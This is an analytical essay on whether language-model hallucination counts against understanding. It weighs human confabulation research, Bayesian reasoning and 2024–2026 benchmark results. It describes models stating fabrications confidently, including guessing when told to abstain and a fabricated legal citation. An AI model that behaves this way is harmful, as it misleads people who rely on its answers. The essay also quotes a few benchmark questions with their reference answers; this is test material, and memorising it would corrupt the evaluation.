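People are in the same position. A historian who understands the French Revolution may not know when a particular deputy was born. Understanding helps with facts that follow from other facts, but it does little for arbitrary ones like a birth date, which a speaker has either come across or not. So a speaker can understand a subject without knowing every fact about it, and a system's answers can track the truth on a wide range of questions even if it has no information about others.

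### What scale and better data can do

Kalai and colleagues make the same distinction for models. Spelling and the matching of parentheses follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow, but an arbitrary fact such as a pet's birthday follows no pattern. A larger model trained on more text will have stored more of these facts, but it will still get questions about facts missing from its training text. It must then either guess or abstain, and storing more facts does not determine which it does.

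Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 40. A larger model answers 90 correctly and guesses wrongly on 10. Users of the larger model will see a quarter as many false answers, which is a great practical gain, but neither model ever abstains. One common definition of the hallucination rate divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions, so the rate is 100% for both models. Scale alone could therefore have fulfilled Altman's prediction of a "much, much better place" without making any model more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer.

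Others hoped that better data would solve the problem. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, said in the exchange with Suleyman that "the output is only as good as the input". Crovitz agreed, and predicted that models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024, a forecast so modest that it would be hard to prove wrong. He had a commercial interest in this remedy, because he is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates news sources and licenses its ratings to Microsoft for use in a chatbot. He also had some evidence from NewsGuard's staff, who tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on a sample of false stories from the news and found that the chatbots spread the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time.

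Cleaner data or a catalogue of known falsehoods should reduce errors of that kind, because the model has learned a claim that somebody else invented. Neither would have helped with Adam Kalai's birthday, because the model lacked the fact, and removing false sentences from its training text would not have supplied it.

### What feedback can do

Feedback could in principle teach a model to abstain when it does not know the answer. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, was more cautious about this than Sutskever. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, he explained how post-training can itself teach a model to make things up. Suppose an example conversation asks "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and gives the correct answer, "Solo". This teaches the model to report what it knows if it learned about the film in pretraining, but to produce an answer it has no basis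 for if it did not. The people who write the examples usually cannot tell which of these they are teaching, because they do not know what the model knows.

To reduce hallucination, Schulman proposed adding training examples in which the assistant expresses uncertainty, questions a false premise or admits a mistake, so that the model learns how to do these things. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens the model's answers that score well, would then teach it when to do them. He thought this could work for simple questions because models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer.

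Longer answers are more difficult because they often mix truth with error. In an extreme case, the only mistake may be in one of a hundred lines of code. The scoring system that OpenAI used at the time learned which of two answers raters would prefer, but not how much better it was, so it gave a poor signal about exactly when to hedge. Raters also lacked the information to check many claims. Schulman said that they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right". That will often be the truth when raters can check an answer, but when they can't, a fluent guess may score better than an honest "I don't know", and more feedback of this kind would make the problem worse.

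Habib said that base models are "surprisingly well calibrated", meaning that their confidence in an answer corresponds well to their chance of being right, and that training on human preferences then undoes this. He expected a quick solution because developers would only have to preserve something that pretraining had already produced. Sutskever expected training on human feedback to cure hallucination. Both could be right if a better form of feedback rewarded calibrated answers, but then the forecast depends on a method that developers still had to find. Even if models understand the world, that doesn't guarantee that developers would find the method in a year.

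A system can also avoid errors without understanding. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model makes no errors if it always says "I don't know" or if it only repeats a memorised text accurately. If Suleyman's forecast had come true, a deflationist could still have asked whether developers had built a system that understands or a very cautious one.

### Who expected elimination

Most of the forecasts came from people who ran AI companies, and all of them except Sutskever were talking about product reliability, with little or no reference to understanding. Not all of their colleagues agreed. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien in 2023 that because models predict the next word, "there will be some rate" at which they do so inaccurately. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, expected that models could learn to distinguish fact from fiction "over time", but gave no date.

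Some of the optimists also doubted that hallucination should be eliminated completely. Altman spoke of a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy, and Habib wanted models to act as "conjecture machines" that propose strange new ideas for people to filter. However, a model could be as inventive as Habib wished without ever hallucinating if it labelled its inventions as conjectures.

Philosophers who defend inflationism have rarely promised an end to hallucination. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest version, on which people may be justified in attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models but should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness. Their defence does not depend on models ceasing to make mistakes. They compare some hallucinations to the false memories that psychologists can induce in healthy people, and argue that failing one task need not mean that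 a model lacks the underlying capacity.

### Three expectations

One might expect a model that understands to make no errors, to make no confident errors, or to hallucinate no more than informed people do. The forecasts do not distinguish between these three expectations.

Making no errors is too strict a test of understanding, because no one who understands a subject is right about all of it. Kalai and colleagues say that the accuracy of models will never reach 100%, and they reject the common idea that better accuracy will eliminate hallucination.

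Avoiding confident errors is a more reasonable goal, because it doesn't require a model to know everything. The model has to recognise when it lacks an answer and adjust what it asserts accordingly. An inflationist who credits models with complete awareness of their own ignorance and a firm aim at truth should expect confident errors to vanish, but crediting them only with reference, or with a large stock of factual knowledge, does not justify that expectation.

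In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that it depends on the measure, but that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways" (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now*, 2025). He limited the claim to well-defined factual questions and accepted that models are still prone to error in open-ended tasks. Around the same time, Anthropic's lawyers had to apologise for a court filing that contained a false citation produced by Claude.

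According to Business Today, Amodei's evidence was that Claude models answered factual quiz questions more accurately than human participants. The article gives no error rates for either group, and accuracy alone can't show which group hallucinates less. On a quiz of 100 questions, a model might get 80 right and 20 wrong, while a person gets 50 right, says "I don't know" to 40 and gets 10 wrong. The model would be much more accurate but would have made twice as many false statements. Its hallucination rate, measured as the share of responses other than correct ones that were false, would be 100%, compared with 20% for the person. A fair comparison would give both the same questions and the same freedom to decline, and would count confident errors separately from correct answers.

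Even a fair comparison would test only some forms of inflationism. Someone who holds that a model understands medicine as well as a doctor should expect it to make confident medical errors about as rarely as doctors do. But inflationism itself requires only one correct attribution. A ten-year-old understands a great deal and would still do badly against an informed adult on most factual tests, so inflationism could be true even if a model did just as badly.

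## When hallucination counts as evidence against understanding

Deflationists predicted that hallucination would persist, and it has. But a correct prediction supports a view only to the extent that the rival view made the outcome less likely. A doctor who suspects measles and predicts a fever learns little when the fever arrives, because flu would have caused one too. She would learn much more from a measles rash. How strongly hallucination counts against understanding therefore depends on how often speakers who do understand make things up.

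### What a correct prediction is worth

The usual measure of support is the likelihood ratio: the probability of an observation on one hypothesis, divided by its probability on the other. Let D be the hypothesis that language models do not understand what they say, U the hypothesis that they do, and E the observation that hallucination has persisted. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(D | E) / P(U | E) = [P(D) / P(U)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | U)].

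In words, the odds on D after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially gives D a probability of 0.5. They think hallucination had a 0.95 probability of persisting if models lack understanding and a 0.8 probability if models have it. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, and the probability they give D rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or about 0.54. If they instead think persistence had only a 0.2 probability given understanding, the ratio is 4.75 and the probability they give D rises to about 0.83. Deflationists make the same prediction in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what inflationists should have expected.

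With the first pair of numbers, the end of hallucination would have taught us more than its persistence did. It had a probability of 0.05 without understanding and 0.2 with it, so credence in D would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. (This assumes that hallucination did not end simply because models refused to answer.)

Finding that each new model also hallucinates adds little evidence, because successive models share most of their design and training methods. Once we know that one chatbot invents court cases, we should expect its successor to do so whether or not it understands, so the second discovery has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the observations were independent, ten of them with a ratio of 1.19 each would multiply to about 5.6 and raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.85.

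The dispute is therefore over P(E | U). This probability is very low by definition if understanding includes always knowing what one doesn't know. If understanding means only using words competently, or referring to things, we have to estimate the probability from speakers who can do this.

### The robustness strategy

Many arguments from hallucination follow a pattern that Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests that other teachers set. The tutor had concluded that she understood arithmetic. Now he has to consider that she cheated, or that he kept reusing questions and she memorised the answers. For a language model, the reasoning runs:

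1. A model that has a capacity should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. The capacity is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

The first step applies only to tasks for which the capacity is enough, and many hallucinations occur on other tasks. For example, giving a wrong birthday for Adam Kalai suggests that a model doesn't recognize its own ignorance, but hardly that it misunderstands the question. The story about Galileo's influence on Aristotle is a better test of understanding, because a model that can give both men's dates and understands influence has everything it needs to reject the question.

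Even there, the failure might have another cause. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the internal abilities that a task requires, from performance, what a speaker does on a given occasion. A tired or distracted person makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Grzankowski and colleagues apply the distinction to a well-known failure of language models, miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to its letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a problem of eyesight rather than of thought.

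"Performance error" could become an excuse for every failure. The explanation of the strawberry case avoids this because it also predicts that the model will do better if someone types the word with spaces between the letters. Without such a prediction, an inflationist who blames performance has only restated the belief that the competence is there.

Deflationists have a similar problem when they explain successes by memorisation. Companies seldom publish their training data, so researchers can rarely show that a model has seen a question before. They can write new questions, but it is unclear how different these must be to rule out memorisation. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle may leave the memorised answer usable. Rewriting it completely may make it harder for people too, since they also rely on having met similar problems.

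It is also unclear how closely a model's mistakes should resemble ours. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a theory could treat this discomfort as essential to belief, in which case a system that never felt it would have no beliefs, or as an accidental feature of human belief. The same choice arises for understanding and fabrication. Anyone who thinks understanding rules out fabrication has to explain why many people who understand still fabricate.

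### People who fabricate

Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory disorder that usually follows a lack of vitamin B1 after years of heavy drinking. Patients often confabulate. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished two forms of confabulation in 1901. One is spontaneous and dream-like. He called the other "confabulation of embarrassment" because patients seem to produce it to cover a gap in memory. Psychologists now call confabulation provoked when a question sets it off, and this form is closest to a chatbot's invented answer.

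*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient, C, with an IQ of 90, not far below the 101 researchers estimated for him before his illness. He did very badly on tests of new learning, and he got the maximum score for facts about his childhood but zero for recent facts about his own life. On questions designed to provoke confabulation, he confabulated most about events in his life, including events about which a healthy person would say "I don't know". He did not confabulate unusually often about general knowledge, although an earlier patient, AB, did. Two patients cannot establish a rule, and Borsutzky, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008), in *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, found that few researchers had studied the matter systematically. But C followed the questions and answered them in meaningful sentences, even though he lacked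 the information and the ability to notice that he lacked it.

Split-brain patients fabricate reasons for their own actions. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left half, which usually controls speech, then has no direct access to what the right half sees. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then chose matching cards. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, picked a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel. The hemisphere that controlled his speech had not received the image of the snow, so the honest answer was that he didn't know why he had picked the shovel. Instead he replied that it was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel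 to clean out the chicken shed.

Other cases follow the same pattern. *A little history goes a long way* reports that when researchers flashed the command "stand up" to one patient's right hemisphere, he stood and said he needed to stretch. These explanations are false, but they are good English and would make sense in another situation. In the chicken shed case, the patient plainly understands what shovels and chicken sheds are for, and he uses that understanding to build the false explanation.

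Healthy people also give false accounts of why they did things. In a supposed consumer survey at a shop, Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*) asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence a later task. For example, those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the share of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that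 Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson qualified their conclusions. They had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they allowed that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A student who said that Tide was the best-known detergent may also have been partly right, since the word pair could have been only one of several causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asked about the causes of a decision and so cannot show that people are unreliable about the process of deciding. The objection matters to philosophers who study introspection, but it matters less for the comparison with language models, because people would still be making confident false statements about causes.

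### False memories and Moses

Two other experiments on healthy people come closer to what chatbots do, because they involve words people have just heard and facts they know.

The first is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, or DRM. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) read six lists of 12 words to 36 students. The words in each list were all related to a word missing from it. For example, one list contained "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". After each list, the students were told to write down the words they remembered without guessing. They wrote down the missing word 40% of the time, about as often as words from the middle of the list. Any other wrong word appeared on only 14% of lists, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the error.

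The students then saw a series of words and judged whether they had heard each one. They accepted 86% of the words they had heard and 84% of the missing words, but only 2% of unrelated words. They said they were sure they had heard 58% of the missing words. According to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, warning people about the trick in advance reduces the illusion but doesn't eliminate it.

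The second study uses questions like "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports four experiments, with 914 participants, on whether people make this mistake out of politeness or laziness. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong name or detail of this kind. The instructions warned them that some questions had no answer, and every question included an option to say so. In the first experiment, students still gave almost half of the distorted questions the answer that would have been right without the error.

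In the second experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach also checked participants' knowledge with direct questions, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. Even on the questions where participants passed this check, the error rate was still 52%. In the third, they paid some students for each right answer and took money away for each wrong one, so that a perfect score was worth €12. The students with the most money at stake gave the mistaken answer to an average of 8.1 of the 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.6 for students with no money at stake.

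This is error despite knowledge, in which a speaker gets something wrong that they get right when asked another way. Galileo's supposed influence on Aristotle is the same kind of mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or small language models also often answered "two" to the question about Moses.

### The parity argument

These studies support an argument that puts people and models on a par:

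1. The people in these studies understand the language they speak.
2. They nevertheless state falsehoods as fact, sometimes about things they know, and sometimes after a warning.
3. A speaker can therefore understand a language and still fabricate.
4. So the fact that a model fabricates is not, by itself, strong evidence that it lacks this kind of understanding.

The first premise is hard to deny. A shopper who misreports her reasons clearly still understands the word "stockings", even if a deflationist could say that she does not understand herself. The second premise is well documented. The third follows from the first two, and it is enough to refute the claim that a system that makes things up cannot possibly understand.

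The fourth step is weaker than the third because it moves from what is possible to what is probable. The likelihood ratio stays close to 1 only if speakers who understand often fabricate in circumstances like those of a chatbot answering questions. The human studies make it hard to defend a value as low as 0.2 for P(E | U), at least if E is only that some hallucinations persist, but they do not establish 0.8 or any other exact value. They also give no reason to think that models understand, since speakers that don't understand can fabricate too, as a parrot does when it says "It's raining" on a dry day.

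Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, uses learning theory to support parity between people and language models, tracing hallucination to two faults they share. In false memorisation, a learner misremembers something it has encountered, like the many people who wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. In false generalisation, a learner generalises wrongly from past experience, as astronomers did when they put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

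The description fits both people and models, but it is so general that it would fit almost any system that learns, including a spam filter. Human false memories also may not be a by-product of our ability to generalise. Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, tested 202 people on the DRM task and on other tasks that measured memory for detail and the ability to generalise. People with better memory for detail had fewer false memories. Once the researchers took this into account, the ability to generalise did not help to predict false recall.

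### Where people and models may differ

One objection is that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and split-brain patients fabricate because of damage or surgery, whereas a language model hallucinates when it is working as its developers built it. This difference makes the patients poor evidence about how often understanding and fabrication occur together, but they are still good evidence that someone who fabricates can also understand. An injury that destroys a person's memory for recent events and the ability to notice the gaps can leave speech and reasoning largely intact. A model might have the same profile without any injury, because its training never gave it the abilities that the patient lost. The objection does not apply to the experiments on shoppers and students.

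A more damaging reply is that healthy people check most of what they say before they say it. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) make this point about the DRM task itself. They measure memory in two ways. If someone studies 50 words and writes down 40, of which 36 are right, she has remembered 72% of the words she studied, but 90% of the words she wrote down are correct. The second figure is the one that matters to a judge deciding whether to believe a witness.

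Koriat and colleagues found that, across 108 DRM studies, people recalled the missing word 34% of the time on average, yet 89% of the words they reported were correct. Among young adults who recalled each list immediately, accuracy was over 93%. People achieve this accuracy by leaving things out. According to Koriat and colleagues, they estimate how likely each memory is to be right and report it only if the estimate passes a threshold, which they raise when accuracy matters more. In one earlier experiment with a strong incentive for accuracy, a quarter of the participants made no errors. Even eight-year-olds are highly accurate when they are free to leave items out.

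In the same example, the woman who wrote down 40 words made 4 errors and left out 10 words. If we treat each omission as an "I don't know", her hallucination rate is 4 out of 14, or 29%, compared with 100% for a model that always guesses.

Studies designed to provoke errors are easy to misread. Koriat and colleagues asked 38 psychology students, who had just read and discussed a chapter on the DRM task, whether a word someone recalls is more likely to be from the list or to be the related word left off it. Only 8% correctly said it is more likely to be from the list, and 84% thought the chances were about equal. A defender of parity who compares the 40% false recall in the original experiment with a chatbot's error rate in ordinary use makes the same mistake, because the lists lead people into one particular error and most of what they report is still true.

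Some of the difference may lie in the situation rather than in the speaker. People fabricate fluently when they have to answer. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), a non-expert wrote 212 answers from memory to questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, which is by cutting DNA, this person described a way of correcting how proteins fold, in plausible biological language. Asked about an American retirement account, the same person invented a 15% tax on withdrawals. These answers look much like a chatbot's, but one person's inventions cannot show what people in general do. Someone who writes down whatever comes to mind on request may also know that it is a guess.

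But models sometimes guess even when they are allowed to abstain. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai even though it was told to answer only if it knew. A healthy adult who had never heard of him would almost certainly have declined. This is the best evidence against parity so far, and it bears directly on whether a model is aware of its own ignorance. If U is the hypothesis that a model monitors its knowledge as well as a healthy adult does, repeated confident guessing under such an instruction is much less probable on U, and the likelihood ratio is large. The ratio is far smaller if U is only the hypothesis that the model understands the word "birthday", because C, the patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, also answered questions that he should have declined.

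A third reply is that similar mistakes can have different causes. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* describes two processes that psychologists use to explain the DRM illusion. Hearing "bed" and "tired" activates the related word "sleep" in memory, and people later fail to notice that they thought of the word rather than heard it in the list. Grzankowski and colleagues only suggest that some hallucinations are comparable to this illusion. A language model could produce the same errors through a different process.

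The parity argument can still hold, because its third step does not require people and models to fabricate for the same reason. The fourth step is more vulnerable, because it uses people to estimate how often a model that understood would fabricate, and human rates may be a poor guide if the causes are different. But then deflationists lose their own estimate too, since their belief that speakers who understand rarely make things up also comes from experience with people. If that experience doesn't apply to models, nobody knows P(E | U), and we can't say how much persistence supports either side.

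### Error patterns that would separate the views

Either side can explain away almost any result by adding assumptions, so a test is informative only if both sides say beforehand how likely they think each outcome is. The hallucination rate alone is a poor test, since a model could have a high or low rate whether or not it understands. The kinds of errors a model makes, and the conditions under which it makes them, should be better evidence.

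A model that says Galileo influenced Aristotle contradicts the dates it gives for the two men, while a wrong birthday is consistent with everything else it says about a person. If a model understands how its facts bear on one another, it should contradict its own information much less often than it fills a gap with a falsehood. If it only continues familiar patterns of words, it should make both kinds of error whenever they sound equally plausible. People also miss contradictions with what they know. In the Moses illusion, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. It is therefore useful to compare the rates of both errors in models with the rates in people who answer the same questions.

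*Sensitivity to changes in meaning.* A speaker who understands a question should change the answer when the meaning changes, and keep it when only the wording does. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. Models reliably answered that the surgeon was his mother. Grzankowski and colleagues note that they still gave this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died. Speckmann and Unkelbach describe an earlier study by Erickson and Mattson, in which people overlooked the error when a question about Noah's Ark named Moses instead of Noah, but never when it named Nixon. A model that accepted Nixon as readily as Moses would be making a mistake that people who understand the story do not make. A model that accepted Moses more readily than Nixon would be less informative, because even simple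 word vectors place "Noah" closer to "Moses" than to "Nixon", and a deflationist would expect a model built on them to show the same pattern.

An inflationist who thinks an obstacle keeps a model from using what it knows should expect the model to recover when the obstacle is removed, even if the help adds no new information. If tokenisation prevents a model from counting letters, separating the letters should fix the problem. If a misleading question causes an error about Aristotle, a reminder to check the dates should be enough. A deflationist who thinks the earlier successes came from memorised wording should expect recovery only when the new wording happens to match something in the training text.

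One test of understanding is whether a model revises related claims after a correction. Suppose a model has placed a composer's birth in 1830, and the user points out that it was 1850. Someone who understands the correction will also change the composer's age at an 1875 opera premiere from 45 to 25, and may doubt a story about a concert in 1845. A system that has only picked up the new date will repeat it when asked but leave the rest unchanged. Because this test works even for facts the model never learned, it distinguishes understanding from the number of facts a model has stored better than most quizzes do.

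Koriat and colleagues find that people's reports are much more accurate when they may leave things out than when they have to answer. The same comparison would show whether a model that is allowed to abstain withholds mainly false answers or just gives fewer answers. A model that abstained at random would lose true and false answers in equal proportion, so its accuracy on the remaining questions would not improve. An improvement would therefore favour the view that the model has some awareness of its own ignorance, while a lack of improvement would count heavily against that awareness but only slightly against competent use of words or reference.

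*Agreement between explanation and action.* Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, asked language models to make computer programs run faster and explain why each change should work. The changes helped 72% of the time, but the explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case, a program sped up slightly, but the processor failed to find data in its fast memory at the same rate as before, although the model had predicted that this rate would fall. When the task was tuning the training of a neural network, where the relevant measurements were directly visible, the pattern reversed, with 90% of the explanations matching the measurements and 60% of the changes helping.

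Chacón Sartori concludes that neither success nor a correct explanation is enough to justify attributing understanding. That seems right, but the mismatch is weaker evidence against understanding than it looks. The shoppers who chose stockings also gave reasons that had little to do with what influenced their choice, as Chacón Sartori acknowledges, and a doctor can diagnose a disease correctly and still pick a treatment that fails. Both sets of figures come from only two kinds of task, and he estimates the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 percentage points. To use the mismatch as a test, researchers would need to give human engineers the same programs and measurements and see how often their explanations fail in the same way.

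## Measured hallucination rates from 2024 to 2026

Measured hallucination rates can test two predictions about the technology, though they cannot settle whether models understand. Deflationists who make the strong prediction say that the rates cannot fall far under the present design. The company leaders who made forecasts in 2023 and 2024 expected them to fall quickly.

The most useful counts come from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched it in November 2025 and has run it on new models since. Unlike most knowledge tests, it counts wrong answers separately from abstentions.

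### What AA-Omniscience counts

The first version of AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded the ambiguous ones. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, so they also checked that the questions were hard enough by trying them on models from many developers. One question asks for a fact as arbitrary as a birthday, the county that contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (Faulkner County).

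The model has no search engine or documents. Its instructions are to reply with just the answer or to make clear that it doesn't know, because admitting this is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model compares each reply with the reference answer and puts it in one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it doesn't know, the reply counts as not attempted.

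A hedged guess also counts as not attempted. In one example, a model answers that it isn't aware who first proposed a famous thought experiment about fake barns, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. (It was Ginet.) The test is therefore close to the definition of hallucination as a false statement without a hedge. It is stricter in one respect, because it counts some answers that are only imprecise as errors. The grading instructions treat "1.5" as incorrect, for example, when the full version number of a piece of software is 1.5.0.

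Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions not attempted. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of all questions that the model answers incorrectly, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0.

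The hallucination rate is not the share of a model's answers that are false, since it leaves the correct answers out altogether.

### A more accurate model that hallucinates more

In November 2026 two of the leading models on the test were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, gives Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model listed, and a net score of 46. The net score is the right answers minus the wrong ones, so out of every 100 questions Fable 5.1 got 68 right and about 22 wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on about 10. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22 of the 32 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of nearly 70%.

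Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. Out of every 100 questions, the model failed to answer 42 correctly, but it gave wrong answers to only 4 or 5 of those. Fable 5.1 answered ten more questions per 100 correctly than Carbon but gave nearly five times as many wrong answers.

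Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced a month before Carbon, contrasts even more sharply with Fable 5.1. Both have a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, but Argon gave about 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones, while Fable 5.1 gave about 68 right and 22 wrong.

Fable 5.1 and Argon tie only because the test deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point for an error, in which case Fable 5.1 would score 57 and Argon 47. With a two-point deduction, Argon would win by 44 to 24. Someone looking for ideas to check later would reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, while a lawyer who needs a citation and has no time to verify it should prefer Argon.

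### Three causes of change

A model's results can improve because it has stored more facts, because it abstains more often, or because it has become better at recognising which questions it can't answer. These changes have different implications for the dispute about understanding. A model that abstains more often doesn't necessarily know more facts or recognise its own ignorance better.

The table shows how each kind of change affects an imaginary model that answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right. In the third row, the model declines 50 questions at random, and in the fourth, it declines 50 that it would have got wrong.

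| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% | −20 | 40% |
| More stored facts | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 60% |
| Random abstention | 20 | 30 | 50 | 38% | −10 | 40% |
| Recognition of ignorance | 40 | 10 | 50 | 17% | 30 | 80% |

The hallucination rate falls steeply in both of the last two rows, even though the model in the third row abstains at random. A lower rate is therefore poor evidence, without accuracy figures, that a model can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. Random abstention also lowers accuracy, so if accuracy holds steady while the wrong answers disappear, the model must be declining the questions it would have got wrong.

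Even then, the ability to choose may not be new. A model may have had some internal measure of confidence all along and guessed anyway because its training rewarded guessing. If developers then rewarded it for abstaining, it would use that ability differently, and its scores would look the same as those in the last row. Unlike hallucination rates, studies that measure a model's confidence directly can show whether the ability is new.

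### From SimpleQA to the end of 2025

OpenAI published an earlier test of this kind, SimpleQA, in October 2024. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues describe how they collected its 4,326 short questions, which were difficult for OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 38% right and 61% wrong, and abstained on 1%. By the definition above, its hallucination rate was 98%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer questions right, 29%, but had a lower hallucination rate, 51%, because it abstained on 35% and got only 36% wrong.

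Hallucination seemed to be getting worse in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their system card, which describes their safety tests, included results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older reasoning model o1 had answered 16% of the questions wrong, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

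OpenAI's percentages appear to be shares of all the questions, so they understate the hallucination rate as defined here. o1 got 47% right and presumably declined 37%, while o3 got 59% right and presumably declined only 8%. o3 therefore answered 29 more questions in every 100 than o1 did, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI similarly said that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more true and more false ones. o4-mini, a smaller model, also answered more questions than o1 but got fewer right (36%).

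Later in 2025 OpenAI showed that hallucination rates could also fall. In the post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, it compared o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 52%. If o4-mini had declined half of the questions at random, it would have got only about 12% right, compared with the newer model's 22%. Judging by this test, the newer model had stored no more facts than o4-mini, but it made about a third as many false statements.

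Few models were cautious in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience. Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had net scores above zero, and the highest was 4.8. Answering "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. This rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that received a false answer, so GPT-5 answered about 49 of every 100 questions falsely.

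These results counted against the hope that scale alone would eliminate hallucination. Among models whose size is public, the larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate at lower rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article announcing the test, points out that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a higher net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2. It did so because its hallucination rate was only 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

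The article also says that all but three of the models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. This is true of difficult questions, as Artificial Analysis specified, but not of questions in general, because the designers chose questions that models get wrong.

### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google's models had been among the worst for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025, had a hallucination rate of 91% on AA-Omniscience, meaning that when it did not have the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Argon followed in autumn 2026 with a rate of 4%, the lowest Artificial Analysis had measured.

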